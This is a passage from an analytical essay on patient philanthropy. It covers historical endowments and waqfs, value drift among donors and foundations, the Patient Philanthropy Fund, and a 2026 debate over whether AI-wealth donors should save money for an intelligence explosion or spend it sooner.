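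This reply justifies waiting better than it justifies control by trustees, since future people don't choose the trustees either. Franklin and Holdeen partly solved this by directing that the money go to governments at the end, so that the donor sets the date and the officials of that time decide what to buy. The objection also depends heavily on the fund's size, because a fund of a few million dollars threatens nobody. A cap on fund size would address the worry about power more directly than a 5% rule, which applies equally to a village foundation and one with $50 billion.

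### What failed endowments prove

The Holdeen, Burt, Thellusson and Franklin funds are too few to give a survival rate. Gwern's *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* argues against patient funds using a much larger group, the waqfs, which were Islamic endowments whose founders permanently dedicated property to a purpose such as a mosque or a hospital. There were probably tens of thousands of them, and few survive. None of the countless endowments of the Greek and Roman world survive, and the Buddhist monasteries of India lost theirs. Gwern adds that wealth attracts attack. The Catholic Church owned about a quarter of England before Henry VIII took its monasteries, and the warlord Oda Nobunaga destroyed Japanese monasteries that had become military powers.

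Trammell replied in his 2020 paper that many of these charities may not have been meant to last, but Gwern answered convincingly that most were. Temples and monasteries were supposed to be eternal, donors paid for yearly masses until the Second Coming, and Islamic law did not allow a temporary waqf.

Trammell's argument about correlation is stronger. Suppose a wave of seizure, such as a regional conquest, has a 0.5% chance of arriving each year and destroys every waqf in its path. The chance that any of them lasts 1,000 years is then 0.7%. If someone splits a billion-dollar waqf into a billion one-dollar waqfs, all of them will almost certainly be gone by then. An observer who counted them as independent cases would conclude that a waqf has less than a one in a billion chance of surviving, when the true chance is 0.7%.

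Gwern replied that real waqfs had separate managers, tasks and property, so correlation would widen the margin of error but not change the failure rate. That is wrong if the failures had a common cause, because a thousand such failures provide little more evidence than one. If a single wave of conquest would end every waqf in a region, finding no survivors after 1,000 years is 99.3% likely at a yearly risk of 0.5% and practically certain at 4.5%, the rate Gwern's figures imply, so the finding hardly helps to choose between the two rates.

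Evidence from more regions would help, but only against very low risks. If ten regions had independent risks and every endowment in all ten disappeared, a yearly risk of 0.1% would produce that result only 1% of the time, while a risk of 0.5% would produce it 94% of the time. So the ancient record is evidence against extremely safe funds, but not against the 0.5% yearly risk that Trammell and Dickens have in mind.

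The dates of the failures would be more informative than the number of survivors after a millennium. If half of all waqfs failed within a century, for example, the yearly risk was about 0.7%, far below Gwern's 4.5%. The reasons for the failures matter too. Kuran's *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* describes how waqf managers, who in principle had to follow their founders' instructions exactly, often got around them, and how the whole system gradually lost legitimacy as a result. Such failures happen one endowment at a time, which supports Gwern's view that they count separately. They also fit the idea that rigid instructions may keep a fund alive for a while without keeping it useful.

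Some endowments have also lasted much longer than a 4.5% annual risk would predict. The City of London set up Bridge House Estates in 1282 to maintain London's bridges, and it still maintains them and uses its surplus to support other charities. Franklin's two funds both lasted 200 years, and at 4.5% a year each had about a one in 10,000 chance of doing so. These cases are famous partly because they survived, but it would take an implausible number of forgotten failures to make them likely at that rate. Gwern replies that England has had unusually secure property rights. A donor can choose to hold a fund in a country with secure property rights, although nobody in 1282 could have known which country that would be.

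The last disagreement is about whether larger holdings are riskier. Trammell doubted that they are, while Gwern dismissed a comparison with pogroms because poor victims have so little to take. Another commenter in the discussion argued that the risk of expropriation has fallen strikingly in rich countries, but Gwern expected it to rise as governments grow and need money. Two cases support Gwern on size, at least for partial losses. Parliament acted against Thellusson's will because of how large the fund might become, and the 2025 tax rises with wealth. Waqfs provide less evidence on this point because most spent their income on services and never tried to grow.

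### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

In 2021 Founders Pledge started a fund based on these arguments. Its 2020 proposal described investments that might grow for centuries or millennia. The fund's launch announcement reported $1 million from founding donors, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund is a special trust inside the British arm of Founders Pledge.

According to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the money stays in a low-cost global share index fund until an extraordinary time, need or opportunity arises. The fund has published no numerical rule for when to stop investing. The 2020 proposal listed a few triggers: a sharp rise in the estimated risk of expropriation, legal or market changes that make investing much less attractive, or an exceptional opportunity that other funders would miss. Trammell, who sits on the management committee, told the news site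 Vox that the fund would do the most good when need suddenly rose or other funding fell.

In an interview that Wiblin and colleagues published in March 2020, Trammell said patient funders probably shouldn't spend on COVID-19, because most of its damage would come within a few years and governments and ordinary donors were willing to pay to address it. He would save patient money for crises with unusually long-lasting effects.

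Until such a moment, the fund makes one small grant a year, worth less than 1% of its assets, to practise grantmaking and build a track record. The grants listed so far are $2,000 in 2023, $2,600 in 2024 and $5,393 in September 2025, just under $10,000 in total. The 2025 grant, about 0.2% of the fund, went to METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Giving What We Can's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* also mentions a grant for an analysis of nuclear security funding after the MacArthur Foundation left the field. Founders Pledge's 2025 report presents a quiet year as the fund working as intended.

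By November 2026 the fund held $3.25 million. Some of the growth since 2021 came from new donations, so the balance is a poor measure of the fund's returns. Founders Pledge pays all the running costs, which is a large hidden subsidy. Spending even $50,000 a year on staff, lawyers and accounts would take about 1.5% of the fund's capital annually.

A committee of five, including Trammell and Hoeijmakers, who led the work to set up the fund, decides on grants. The 2020 proposal suggested that the legal documents state a permanent purpose in moral terms, starting from the idea of benefiting all sentient beings, and not mention investing. Trustees could change strategy, and a careful process for choosing successors would protect the fund's aims. This design is meant to avoid the choice between a loose charter and a rigid one that troubled Gwern, but it depends on every generation of trustees choosing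 the next one well.

The fund is also supposed to become independent when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years. According to Founders Pledge, the ten-year route requires at least $10 million, the size at which private equity investments become practical. To grow from $3.25 million to $10 million by late 2031, the fund would have to gain about 25% a year. At an ordinary 7.5% a year before inflation, it would reach only $4.7 million, so it would need more than $5 million in new gifts. If it stays a trust, the British limit on accumulating income may also apply from 2042, but only to dividends and interest.

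Rojc calls the fund superfluous. Foundations, donor-advised funds and rich families already hold trillions of dollars that they could use in an emergency, but Rojc thinks they lack the will to spend. Even $100 million would be small compared with what one billionaire or government can commit. He would prefer funds that each commit to one threat and build expertise in it. Bouchard similarly argues that existing foundations can redirect their spending when a crisis comes.

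The objection is correct about the fund's present size, but it depends on other donors eventually wanting to pay for the same things, and a patient fund is useful when they don't. In Trammell's model with η at 1, a $3.25 million fund with a δ of 0.5% that shares a cause with $10 billion of less patient money should start spending after about 250 years. By that standard, five quiet years don't indicate failure. They would be a mistake if the next few years turn out to be as important as MacAskill expects, and the committee would have to recognise that importance while its small grants are still paying for the measurements.

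## Evidence on value drift in people and institutions

A patient fund does good only if, when the time comes to spend, the people who control it still want roughly what its founders wanted. A donor may lose interest in giving. After its founder has gone, an institution may adopt aims the founder would have rejected. The people in charge may also learn more and settle on better aims, which the founder would have accepted after the same reflection.

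A loss of interest and a betrayal of the founder's aims both raise δ, the funder's yearly sum of risks, because the money stops serving its purpose. A change that serves those aims better does not raise δ. Suppose a donor sets up a fund to train guide dogs, and her trustees later learn that the same money would prevent blindness in many more people. If she would have agreed to the switch after seeing the figures, it makes every dollar do more good by her own standards. She delayed spending partly in the hope of such discoveries, so counting them as drift would lead her to set δ too high and spend too soon.

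Outsiders can rarely tell value drift from moral improvement. A foundation's accounts show that it left its first cause, but not why. The founder is often dead, and trustees who have changed their minds sincerely believe that they have improved. Effective altruists tend to think that other people are more likely to drift than they are. One useful sign of drift is that the person gains from the change, like the donor in MacAskill's example who grew richer and then stopped believing in strong duties to give. But this sign is weak for trustees, who usually gain nothing either way.

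### How long people keep giving

The largest record comes from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income for life. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, pooled people who pledged between 2013 and 2023 and worked out what share of them recorded a gift in each later year. The share started at 59%, fell quickly and then levelled off. Whitfield fitted this curve, where t is the number of years since the pledge:

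P(t) = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^t

The reported share of pledgers recording a gift is 44% after one year, 36% after two and 29% after five. Over five years the number recording a gift halves, equivalent to a steady loss of 13% a year. Pledgers who continued gave about $8,500 a year each, and that amount hardly changed among recent groups.

Pledgers don't have to record their gifts, so actual giving may be higher than the records show. Giving What We Can surveyed people who had recorded nothing in 2023. Only about 10% replied, and 28 of the 48 respondents had given something. The charity then followed up with 50 people who hadn't replied. Six gave a figure, which was zero in every case, and two others said they had given but named no figure. Whitfield concluded that people who had kept giving were much more likely to answer the first survey, and that only about 5% of those with no recorded gifts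 had given. On that basis, about 40% of all pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023. Six answers are thin evidence, but the records may also overstate giving. Until recently, the website counted a recurring gift every year until the pledger cancelled it, and correcting for this could cut the estimate of recorded lifetime giving by 20% or more.

A year without a gift isn't always evidence of value drift. Most people who answered the follow-up survey either meant to give again or had no income that year. But people who no longer care about their pledge probably ignored both surveys.

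According to the newest figures, from Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* (June 2026), pledgers drop out faster than Whitfield had estimated, but those who stay give more as the years pass. The average new pledger should still give about $100,000 in a lifetime. Counting dropouts therefore overstates how much money is lost to drift. People who took a temporary pledge before the lifetime one stay much longer, though the temporary pledge may simply screen out those who would have left.

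Other evidence covers effective altruists more broadly. The table turns each result into a steady yearly rate.

| Group | Period | Share lost | Yearly rate | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledgers recording a gift | First five years | 51% | 13% | Misses unrecorded gifts, counts some that stopped |
| 38 donors known to one observer | Five years | 55% | 15% | Counts a cut from 50% of income to 10% as a loss |
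| About 1,500 people in a 2014 survey | Four years | 40% | 12% | Counts people who merely skipped the later survey |
| 69 people at a 2014 retreat | Six years | 14% | 2.6% | Attendees were unusually committed |
| 24 speakers at that retreat | Six years | 4% | 0.7% | Rests on one person leaving |
| 129 staff of effective altruist organisations | One year | 4.7% | 4.7% | Misses useful work elsewhere |

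The rates differ about twentyfold, and the main reason is probably how closely people's jobs and friendships tie them to the movement. Of the 24 speakers, 20 were working for effective altruist organisations six years later, so unlike a donor who sends money once a year, they had colleagues who would notice if they lost interest. All of these counts except the pledge figures end before FTX's collapse in 2022, which badly embarrassed the movement.

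People are bad at predicting whether they will stay involved. In a 2024 survey, 86% of effective altruists thought they would probably still be involved in three years, and only 5% thought it unlikely. If 12% left each year, 68% would remain after three years. The survey reached only people who hadn't already left, and many of the 38 donors in the table had also once been very confident they would stay.

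### One donor over thirty years

Suppose a donor plans to invest her savings for 30 years and then give everything away. If her chance of losing interest is a constant 13% a year, the chance that she gives the money away is 0.87^30, or about 1.5%. If she instead follows Whitfield's curve, on which almost everyone who will leave does so within five years, the chance is about 47%. A compromise, in which people who last five years then leave at 2% a year, gives 29%.

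Under all three answers, about half of the donors have left after five years, and the answers differ mainly in what happens after that. Whitfield's ten years of data support the answer in which losses level off, because most of the losses came in the first two years, but nobody has followed such donors for 30 years. Most effective altruists were under 35 in 2020, so few had yet reached middle age with children and a mortgage.

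Whether the plan is worthwhile depends on which of these answers is right. At 5% a year her money grows 4.3-fold over 30 years, so the expected gift is 2.0 times her original savings if the chance that she still gives is 47%, 1.3 times if it is 29%, and less than a tenth of them if it is 1.5%. If the cost of doing good rises by 2% a year, she needs 1.8 times her savings to match what she could do today, and only the 47% case exceeds that, by a small margin. The calculation treats drift as all or nothing, and a donor who has half lost interest might still give half. Even so, a typical pledger who wants to wait 30 years shouldn't keep the money where she can spend it on herself.

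### Rich donors who put it off

Very rich donors tend to postpone their giving plans rather than abandon them. Bradach (2026), in *Slow Philanthropy*, draws on 25 years at Bridgespan, a nonprofit consultancy for charities and donors. American households with at least $500 million give away about 1.2% of their assets a year, and that share was about the same in 2023 as in 2017. At that rate, a family's fortune would take 57 years to fall to half of what it would have been without any giving. About half of American billionaires are already 70 or older.

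Many of these people have promised to give much more. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010, and around 200 of the wealthiest Americans have signed it, publicly promising to give at least half their wealth during their lives or at death. By one count that Bradach cites, fewer than half of the signatories who have died met the promise, and only one living family has. The count is uncertain because estates disclose little, and it may miss grants that donors have committed but not yet paid. Most signatories are still alive and have time to meet the promise.

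Bradach thinks most of these donors are sincere but delay because waiting has little downside for them. Donors face no penalty for leaving the money in the bank another year, whereas a failed gift embarrasses them and even a successful one leaves them with less money. Bradach has met donors over 75 who intend to give away most of their money but have no plan for doing so. Most donors who do start giving ask after about ten years whether they have had any real impact, and many then give less for a while.

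Estates worth more than $50 million leave about 20% of their value to charity, and only about half leave anything. Heirs or trustees then choose many of the causes. One billionaire told Bradach that families don't leave the choice to the next generation for the reason a patient philanthropist might hope, which is that it will know more.

A patient funder and a procrastinator look the same from outside, since both have growing assets and make small gifts. A stopping rule written in advance would distinguish them, because other people could check whether the funder followed it. Karnofsky's worry that long postponement becomes an excuse fits Bradach's donors well.

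### When a foundation outlives its founder

Nobody seems to have counted how often foundations abandon their founders' aims. Dickens's estimate of 0.5% value drift a year for institutions is rough, so researchers have to rely on individual cases more than they should.

The most famous complaint came from Henry Ford II, who resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in December 1976 after 33 years as a trustee. His father, Edsel Ford, set up the foundation in 1936 with a charter that commits it to scientific, educational and charitable purposes for the public welfare. After Edsel and Edsel's father, Henry, died in the 1940s, the foundation received most of the shares in the Ford Motor Company, which spared the family an enormous tax bill and left the family in control of the company. In his resignation letter, Henry Ford II called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that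 its work, and the universities it supported, showed little recognition of this. He suggested that the system that made the foundation possible was probably worth preserving.

Critics of foundations often cite the letter as proof of drift, but the charter doesn't mention capitalism, and Henry Ford II had himself commissioned the study that in 1949 gave the foundation its programme on peace, democracy and education. His disappointment also doesn't tell us what his father Edsel, the founder, would have thought. The case does show that a broad charter does little to protect a founder's intentions, because trustees can hardly violate a commitment to the public welfare. A founder who cares about something narrower has to write it down.

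When Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, California, died in 1975, her will left oil shares worth about $10 million to the San Francisco Foundation for use in her own county. Shell bought the oil company in 1979, and the bequest grew to several hundred million dollars in one of the richest counties in the United States. In 1984 the foundation asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer parts of the Bay Area. It relied on *cy pres*, a doctrine that lets a judge redirect a charitable gift when its terms become impossible or impracticable to carry out. The foundation argued that Buck would have wanted this had she foreseen how large her gift would become. In 1986 the judge refused, ruling that greater need elsewhere does not make a gift impracticable, even if spending it at home is inefficient. The San Francisco Foundation gave up the trust, and a new foundation in Marin took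 it over.

The San Francisco Foundation based its argument on what the donor would have valued on reflection, and it may have been right. But the judge could not ask her, and if courts readily accepted such arguments, any trustee who thought of a better use for a gift could redirect it. Other judges have been more flexible. In 2004, a Pennsylvania judge let the Barnes Foundation move its paintings to central Philadelphia, although Albert Barnes had ordered that they stay exactly where he had hung them.

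The Buck case is especially relevant to patient funds. Buck's terms suited $10 million but fitted badly once the sum grew more than twentyfold in a few years. A patient founder intends her money to grow that much, so she should expect any detailed instructions to fit worst when the fund is ready to spend.

### A fixed closing date

Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, made the classic argument against perpetual endowments in *The Atlantic Monthly* in 1929. He wrote that endowments outlive the needs that inspired them, and that their trustees become cautious and bureaucratic. He also trusted later generations to be as humane and able as his own, and to meet their own needs. He ordered his own fund, which helped build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the American South, to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund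 closed in 1948.

Patient philanthropists reject Rosenwald's trust in later generations, at least if Trammell is right that each generation cares too little about the next. But Rosenwald's point about trustees holds either way. If an institution has a 0.5% chance each year of abandoning its original values, the risk is about 10% over 20 years and 39% over a century. The real difference is probably larger, because the founder, or people who knew her, can still be in charge when a fund closes within 20 years.

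Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops, followed this approach with the Atlantic Philanthropies. Its board decided in 2002 to spend the whole endowment. The foundation made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020, while Feeney was still alive, having given away about $8 billion. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would spend about $200 billion over 20 years and close at the end of 2045. The foundation had spent about $100 billion in its first 25 years.

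Closing early gives up the gains from waiting. A fund that earns 5% after inflation must pay out about 8% of its capital in the first year to spend evenly over 20 years, far more than the 1% or 2% that the steady models usually recommend for a patient funder. If waiting adds 1% a year to the good a dollar does, as it did for the donor in the first example, a dollar does 1.2 times as much good after 20 years and 2.7 times as much after a century. A short life also suits some goals badly. Bradach notes that major social changes, when they happen at all, take 45 years on average, while Schmidt (2013), in *“Deliberate Deployment” or Perpetuity?*, gives 15 to 30 years as the usual life of a foundation that plans to close.

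Schmidt also blames the popularity of perpetual foundations on accountants, lawyers and investment managers, who recommend a permanent foundation that pays out the legal minimum and rarely ask donors when they think the money would do the most good. The phrase "spending down" makes the alternative sound wasteful, so Schmidt suggests calling it "deliberate deployment". The complaint also applies to patient giving, because a foundation that lasts forever only because nobody raised the question has not chosen to be patient.

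A foundation's closing date constrains its founder only if the founder can't move it. Gates had planned for his foundation to outlive him by 20 years, but he changed his mind and brought the closing date forward. Because he was alive to make that change, he could also have pushed the date back.

### Giving up the right to take it back

An irrevocable transfer protects against the most common kind of drift, a donor's loss of interest. Feeney moved his share of the duty-free business to his foundation in 1984, 18 years before it set a closing date. Most donors can do the same on a smaller scale with a donor-advised fund. These funds held about $325 billion in 2024.

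The transfer seems to work partly because it splits giving into two steps. Bradach argues that donors stall mainly when choosing recipients, so they give more readily if they can commit the money first and choose later. Founders Pledge applies this to entrepreneurs, who promise an average of 2% of their shares before they know whether the company will succeed. More than 2,300 founders have signed pledges worth over $13.6 billion, and more than $1.9 billion of that has reached charities. Bradach suggests that people find it easier to give away money they don't yet have. A young patient donor could use this by committing a share of her future pay rises.

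Setting money aside first and choosing recipients later also lets donors delay the second step. InvestmentNews' *Gates and Buffett's Giving Pledge is 15 years old* reports that 79% of the $201 billion given by the original signatories went to private foundations, where it may sit indefinitely. By Bradach's figures, donor-advised funds pay out about 25% of their assets a year on average and foundations about 7%, but some accounts stay idle for years, and transfers from one donor-advised fund to another often count as grants. A slow payout is not in itself a problem for a patient funder, but she may lose interest and still be the one choosing the recipients.

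Few living donors will give up the choice of where their money goes. In Boston in the 1970s, some donors let other institutions allocate their money. The first year went well, but then the donors asked for more information and involvement and grew frustrated, and the scheme collapsed.

The main drawback of an irrevocable transfer is that the donor can't undo it if she falls ill, or if she comes to think the best use of her money is one that charity law forbids, such as an election campaign. She can still change causes, so she can still act on most of what she learns. For someone who faces a 10% yearly chance of losing interest in giving, the transfer seems worthwhile.

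### A written constitution

A constitution can bind the trustees as well as the donor by fixing what the money is for and who may change it. The stricter it is, the longer it preserves the founder's mistakes. Bryan Mullanphy, a former mayor of St. Louis, died in 1851 and left a third of his estate to help poor emigrants who passed through the city on their way west. Within a few decades hardly any such travellers remained, and the money piled up. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left a fortune for a school for poor white orphan boys. His terms kept Black children out until 1968, when federal courts ended the exclusion after more than a decade of lawsuits. A constitution that protects the founder's values makes it harder for trustees to learn that those values were wrong, as in Girard's case, than that circumstances have changed, as in Mullanphy's.

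A simple voting model shows why one rule has both effects. Suppose five trustees vote independently on whether to change the fund's aims. Each has a 20% chance of supporting a harmful change and a 70% chance of supporting a beneficial one.

| Votes needed | Harmful change passes | Improvement passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 17% |

Raising the threshold from three votes to four stops almost nine in ten of the harmful changes that would have passed, but also more than a third of the improvements. A voting rule doesn't distinguish good reasons from bad ones, so anything that makes bad changes harder to pass makes good ones harder too. Real trustees choose their successors and read the same newspapers, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and a high threshold protects less than the table suggests.

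How tight a fund's rules should be depends on whether it would learn faster than it would drift. If trustees who can change causes find uses for the money that improve by g a year, but run a yearly risk d of losing the founder's aims, then freedom to change is better whenever g is greater than d, since a fund tied permanently to one cause has neither the gain nor the risk. If d is 0.5%, as Dickens supposed for institutions, even slow learning justifies the freedom. If d is 10%, as he supposed for an individual, even the 7–8% a year by which GiveWell's ratings rose isn't enough. So an individual donor should firmly restrict her own future choices, while the founder of a lasting institution should fix a broad moral purpose, forbid trustees to benefit personally, and leave the choice of causes open.

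A founder can also slow changes down. If trustees must approve a change twice, five years apart, one that came from a passing fashion or a forceful chairman will often fail the second time, while one based on a sound argument will usually still seem justified. The delay can leave an ordinary foundation making inferior grants for five more years, but it does little harm to a patient fund, which makes hardly any grants while it grows. The exception is a sudden crisis or opportunity, when waiting five years may mean the money comes too late to make a difference.

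## The 2026 dispute over saving money for an intelligence explosion

Some donors think an intelligence explosion is the rare opportunity a patient fund should wait for, and they expect it within a few years. Many of them own shares in the companies that might cause it, so they may have enormous sums to give when it starts. In July 2026 MacAskill and Davidson argued that large donors should keep most of their money invested until then. Others who expect equally fast AI progress replied that donors should spend much more of it before then.

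### Where the money comes from

Most of the new wealth is in OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, owns roughly a quarter of it. Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, and many employees have pledged part of theirs. In the July 2026 discussion that Asterisk published, Berger put the total at perhaps $400 billion, about half of it belonging to the OpenAI Foundation. He thought donors might spend 10% of this a year, or $40 billion. That is about five times what the Gates Foundation spends, and about as much as the American government cut from foreign aid in 2025.

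Anthropic has since listed on the stock market, and was worth $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The founders' pledge came to $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). A new Public Benefit Fund with 5% of the shares, together with staff pledges and company matches, could provide $156 billion. That sum appears not to include the founders' pledge, because the pledge and the fund alone would come to more than $156 billion. Together the two sums make $268 billion. If the OpenAI Foundation's stake is still worth what Berger thought, adding it brings the total to about $470 billion, and 10% of that a year is $47 billion.

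Nobody knows how quickly the money will reach charities. Reich said in the same discussion that rich Americans usually give away 1–1.5% of their wealth each year. At that rate, the $470 billion would yield only $5–7 billion a year. The OpenAI Foundation has promised to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, about half a percent of its stake. But Reich also thought the $5–7 billion estimate might be far too low. People who expect AI to bring abundance within ten or twenty years should expect less need for charity after that, so they will spend fast if they act on their beliefs.

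The sums also depend on the volatile share prices of two companies. Stan (2026) noted in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that the next $40 billion a year depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic has now listed, but employees usually have to wait some months after a listing to sell their shares.

### The case for holding back

MacAskill and Davidson, who both work at the research organisation Forethought, set out their argument on its podcast. They think a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect very high returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times her money, because share prices don't yet reflect what AI will do. They also deny that she must spend everything before AGI arrives. An intelligence explosion would take time, they say, and while it lasted she could pay AI systems to do the research and other work that she now has to hire people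 for.

Hiring is central to the argument. A charity that wants to double its output today has to find, train and manage new people, which takes years. If AI systems could fully replace those people, a donor could turn money into work as fast as she could buy computing time. Forethought's examples of such work include defences against engineered diseases, information security, and research on the inner workings of AI models. Money could also speed up research on neglected subjects that need no laboratory, such as population ethics.

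MacAskill and Davidson also expect prices to change strangely. When thinking becomes cheap, arrangements that assume it is expensive, such as patents, stop making sense. Large institutions will be slow to adjust, so donors who adapt faster could find "crazy philanthropic bargains" for a while. One project might be to ensure that superintelligent medical and financial advice reaches more than a small elite.

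MacAskill has several doubts about saving money for an intelligence explosion. New donors may crowd out the old ones, and a richer world may offer worse opportunities to do good. Donors who spend too much too quickly may attract grifters. In early 2022, when FTX money was plentiful, some effective altruists complained about applicants who pretended to care about the cause. Donors may also lose their original values while they wait, so he suggests that they give their money irrevocably to independent foundations with constitutions. His biggest worry is that charities may learn to spend large sums well only by trying things in the real world, one after another, and that no amount of AI labour could speed this up.

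MacAskill's draft figure for spending before the end of 2029 is 5% of the budget. Carol N proposes 30–50% in a reply for Manifund, a platform through which donors fund charitable projects. For a donor with $20 billion, MacAskill's figure means spending $1 billion in about three years, or roughly $300 million a year, which fits his view that there are now good opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions a year. If the other $19 billion grows tenfold, the donor will have $190 billion for the intelligence explosion. If the donor spends $8 billion (40%) early instead, the remaining $12 billion will grow to $120 billion, which is $70 billion less.

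Both proposals are slower than the earlier models of AI safety spending, which mostly assumed that money becomes useless when AGI arrives.

### Could a donor really make 10 or 100 times her money?

Early investors in AI have already made gains of this size. Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion share options with an average exercise price of $2.91 (Cameron 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). At $83 a share, those shares were worth about 28 times what employees had to pay for them.

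This is harder to repeat from the new price. A tenfold rise would make Anthropic worth $15 trillion, and a hundredfold rise $150 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. A donor who expects a hundredfold return must either believe that AI will greatly enlarge the world economy and that shareholders will keep much of the gain, or pick much smaller companies that succeed.

One reader of Manifund's post objected that if such returns were easy to get, everyone able to follow MacAskill's advice should instead start a rival to Jane Street, a very profitable trading firm. Manifund replied that investors who expected AGI had obvious choices, such as Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, and that these had done far better than the market for a couple of years. The reader agreed that they were great investments and owned as much of them as possible, but thought it was a mistake to treat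 their future returns as known.

AI shares could also crash. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent reported that Claude had put the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that most of AI safety's big funders, not only the companies' employees, depend heavily on AI shares. If so, a crash would make nearly all of them poorer at once, and a donor who had kept her money elsewhere would then provide a much larger share of the remaining funding. That is a reason for some donors to hold other assets, though another respondent pointed out that money for AI safety may matter less if AI progress has stalled.

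### Ten billion dollars out of a trillion

Carol N accepts that AI shares may do very well, but objects that the people about to become donors own the same shares. Suppose a donor can give $1 billion this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding. If she waits until her money has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other donors are preparing to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion. Her $10 billion will be only about 1% of the total. If her impact is proportional to her share of all giving, waiting makes it about fifty times smaller.

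The return on AI shares does not affect this result. If the shares rose a hundredfold, she would have $100 billion out of $10 trillion, which is still 1%. The loss comes entirely from the newcomers, who would give, even at today's share prices, a hundred times as much as the other donors give now. Trammell's patient funder waits because other people's money runs out first. Here the other money arrives later, so by the same reasoning the existing donor should spend early.

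Measuring impact by share of total giving assumes that η is 1. If η is lower, a large sum keeps more of its value when others are also giving a lot to the cause. The table shows the good the donor does by waiting as a multiple of the good she would do by giving now. In the last column, newcomers give $4 billion a year to her cause at today's share prices, a tenth of Berger's $40 billion.

| η | Shares rise 10-fold, others give $1 trillion | Shares rise 100-fold, others give $10 trillion | Shares rise 10-fold, others give $40 billion |
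|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 11 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.3 |

In Carol N's example, waiting is better than giving now only if η is below about 0.35. Cook and Corlouer guessed that η is 0.7 for AI safety research, and at that value giving now is better in every column, though only narrowly in the last. The last column is probably more realistic than the first for most causes, because the newcomers will spread their money widely.

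There are signs that extra money does lose value in global health. An Economist article, published in Albanian by Shqipmedia as *Bumi i IA-së në Silicon Valley po ndryshon filantropinë amerikane* (2026), warns that the cost of saving one more child, now about $5,000, may soon rise as AI money arrives.

Cheap AI labour doesn't justify waiting when η is 1. If a dollar buys a hundred times as much research during the intelligence explosion, it does so for every donor. Total research then rises a hundredfold, each extra unit is worth a hundredth as much, and the value of an extra dollar stays the same. MacAskill therefore also needs to claim either that η will be much lower by then, because AI workers remove the hiring bottleneck and open up new kinds of project, or that doubling the effort will matter far more during the explosion than it does now.

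Manifund's argument depends on returns to spending diminishing slowly now and quickly later. A donor who spends 40% of her budget by 2029 instead of 5% has to find uses for eight times as much money in the same three years. If good projects run out quickly today, much of that money will do little good.

When η is 1, existing donors should raise their spending until today's total giving to the cause matches what the newcomers would give each year at today's share prices. A dollar given now is worth one divided by today's total giving. A saved dollar and the newcomers' giving both grow with share prices, so the saved dollar is worth one divided by what the newcomers would give each year at today's prices.

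Suppose newcomers would give $4 billion a year to the cause favored by the donor with $20 billion, and other donors now give it $1 billion a year. She should add $3 billion a year, or $9 billion by the end of 2029, which is 45% of her fund. But if each doubling of effort during the intelligence explosion does three times as much good as a doubling now, total annual giving now should be only a third of $4 billion. She should then add about $330 million a year, or 5% of her fund over three years.

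In this example, tripling the importance of the later period is enough to move her from Manifund's figure to MacAskill's. The calculation omits her own later spending, which would make the later period more crowded with funding and so favours giving more now. It also omits newcomers who start giving before 2030, which favours giving less now.

### What takes calendar time

A new organisation has to work out what to do, build trust among its staff and earn credibility with outsiders. Carol N thinks this takes years however much money a donor has. Early grants also give the donor practice and results to learn from. Carol N doubts that a donor can move quickly from giving small sums to giving huge ones and still give well.

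MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks the best use of money will often be spending now that lets a donor give more, and more effectively, when the crucial time comes, which he distinguishes from ordinary gifts and investment. Carol N replies that such spending is hardly different from ordinary giving, because most gifts to young organisations prepare them to use more money later. The gap between 5% and 30–50% may therefore narrow once the two sides decide which grants count as preparation.

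Preparation alone probably justifies spending more than 5%. If the donor with $20 billion gave 100 new organisations $10 million a year each until the end of 2029, she would spend $3 billion, or 15% of her fund, though 100 good ones may not exist. Berger, whose job is to find such organisations, told the *Asterisk* audience that donors who already have money available should probably spend it faster, as Coefficient Giving is trying to do.

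Some work depends on physical processes that faster thinking can't shorten much. In the discussion of Carol N's post, Denkenberger gave the examples of growing crops under simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. He thinks the risk of nuclear war and pandemics will be much higher close to AGI, so this work should be finished well before then.

Elections also have fixed dates, so money saved until 2030 cannot change who wins in 2028. Carol N expects people to spend $20 billion on the American elections of 2026 and probably much more in 2028, and argues that having wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. But the share argument weakens this example, since a donor who gives $100 million to a $20 billion contest supplies half a percent of the total. She would do better to fund races or policy questions that attract little money.

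### Whether money will still matter

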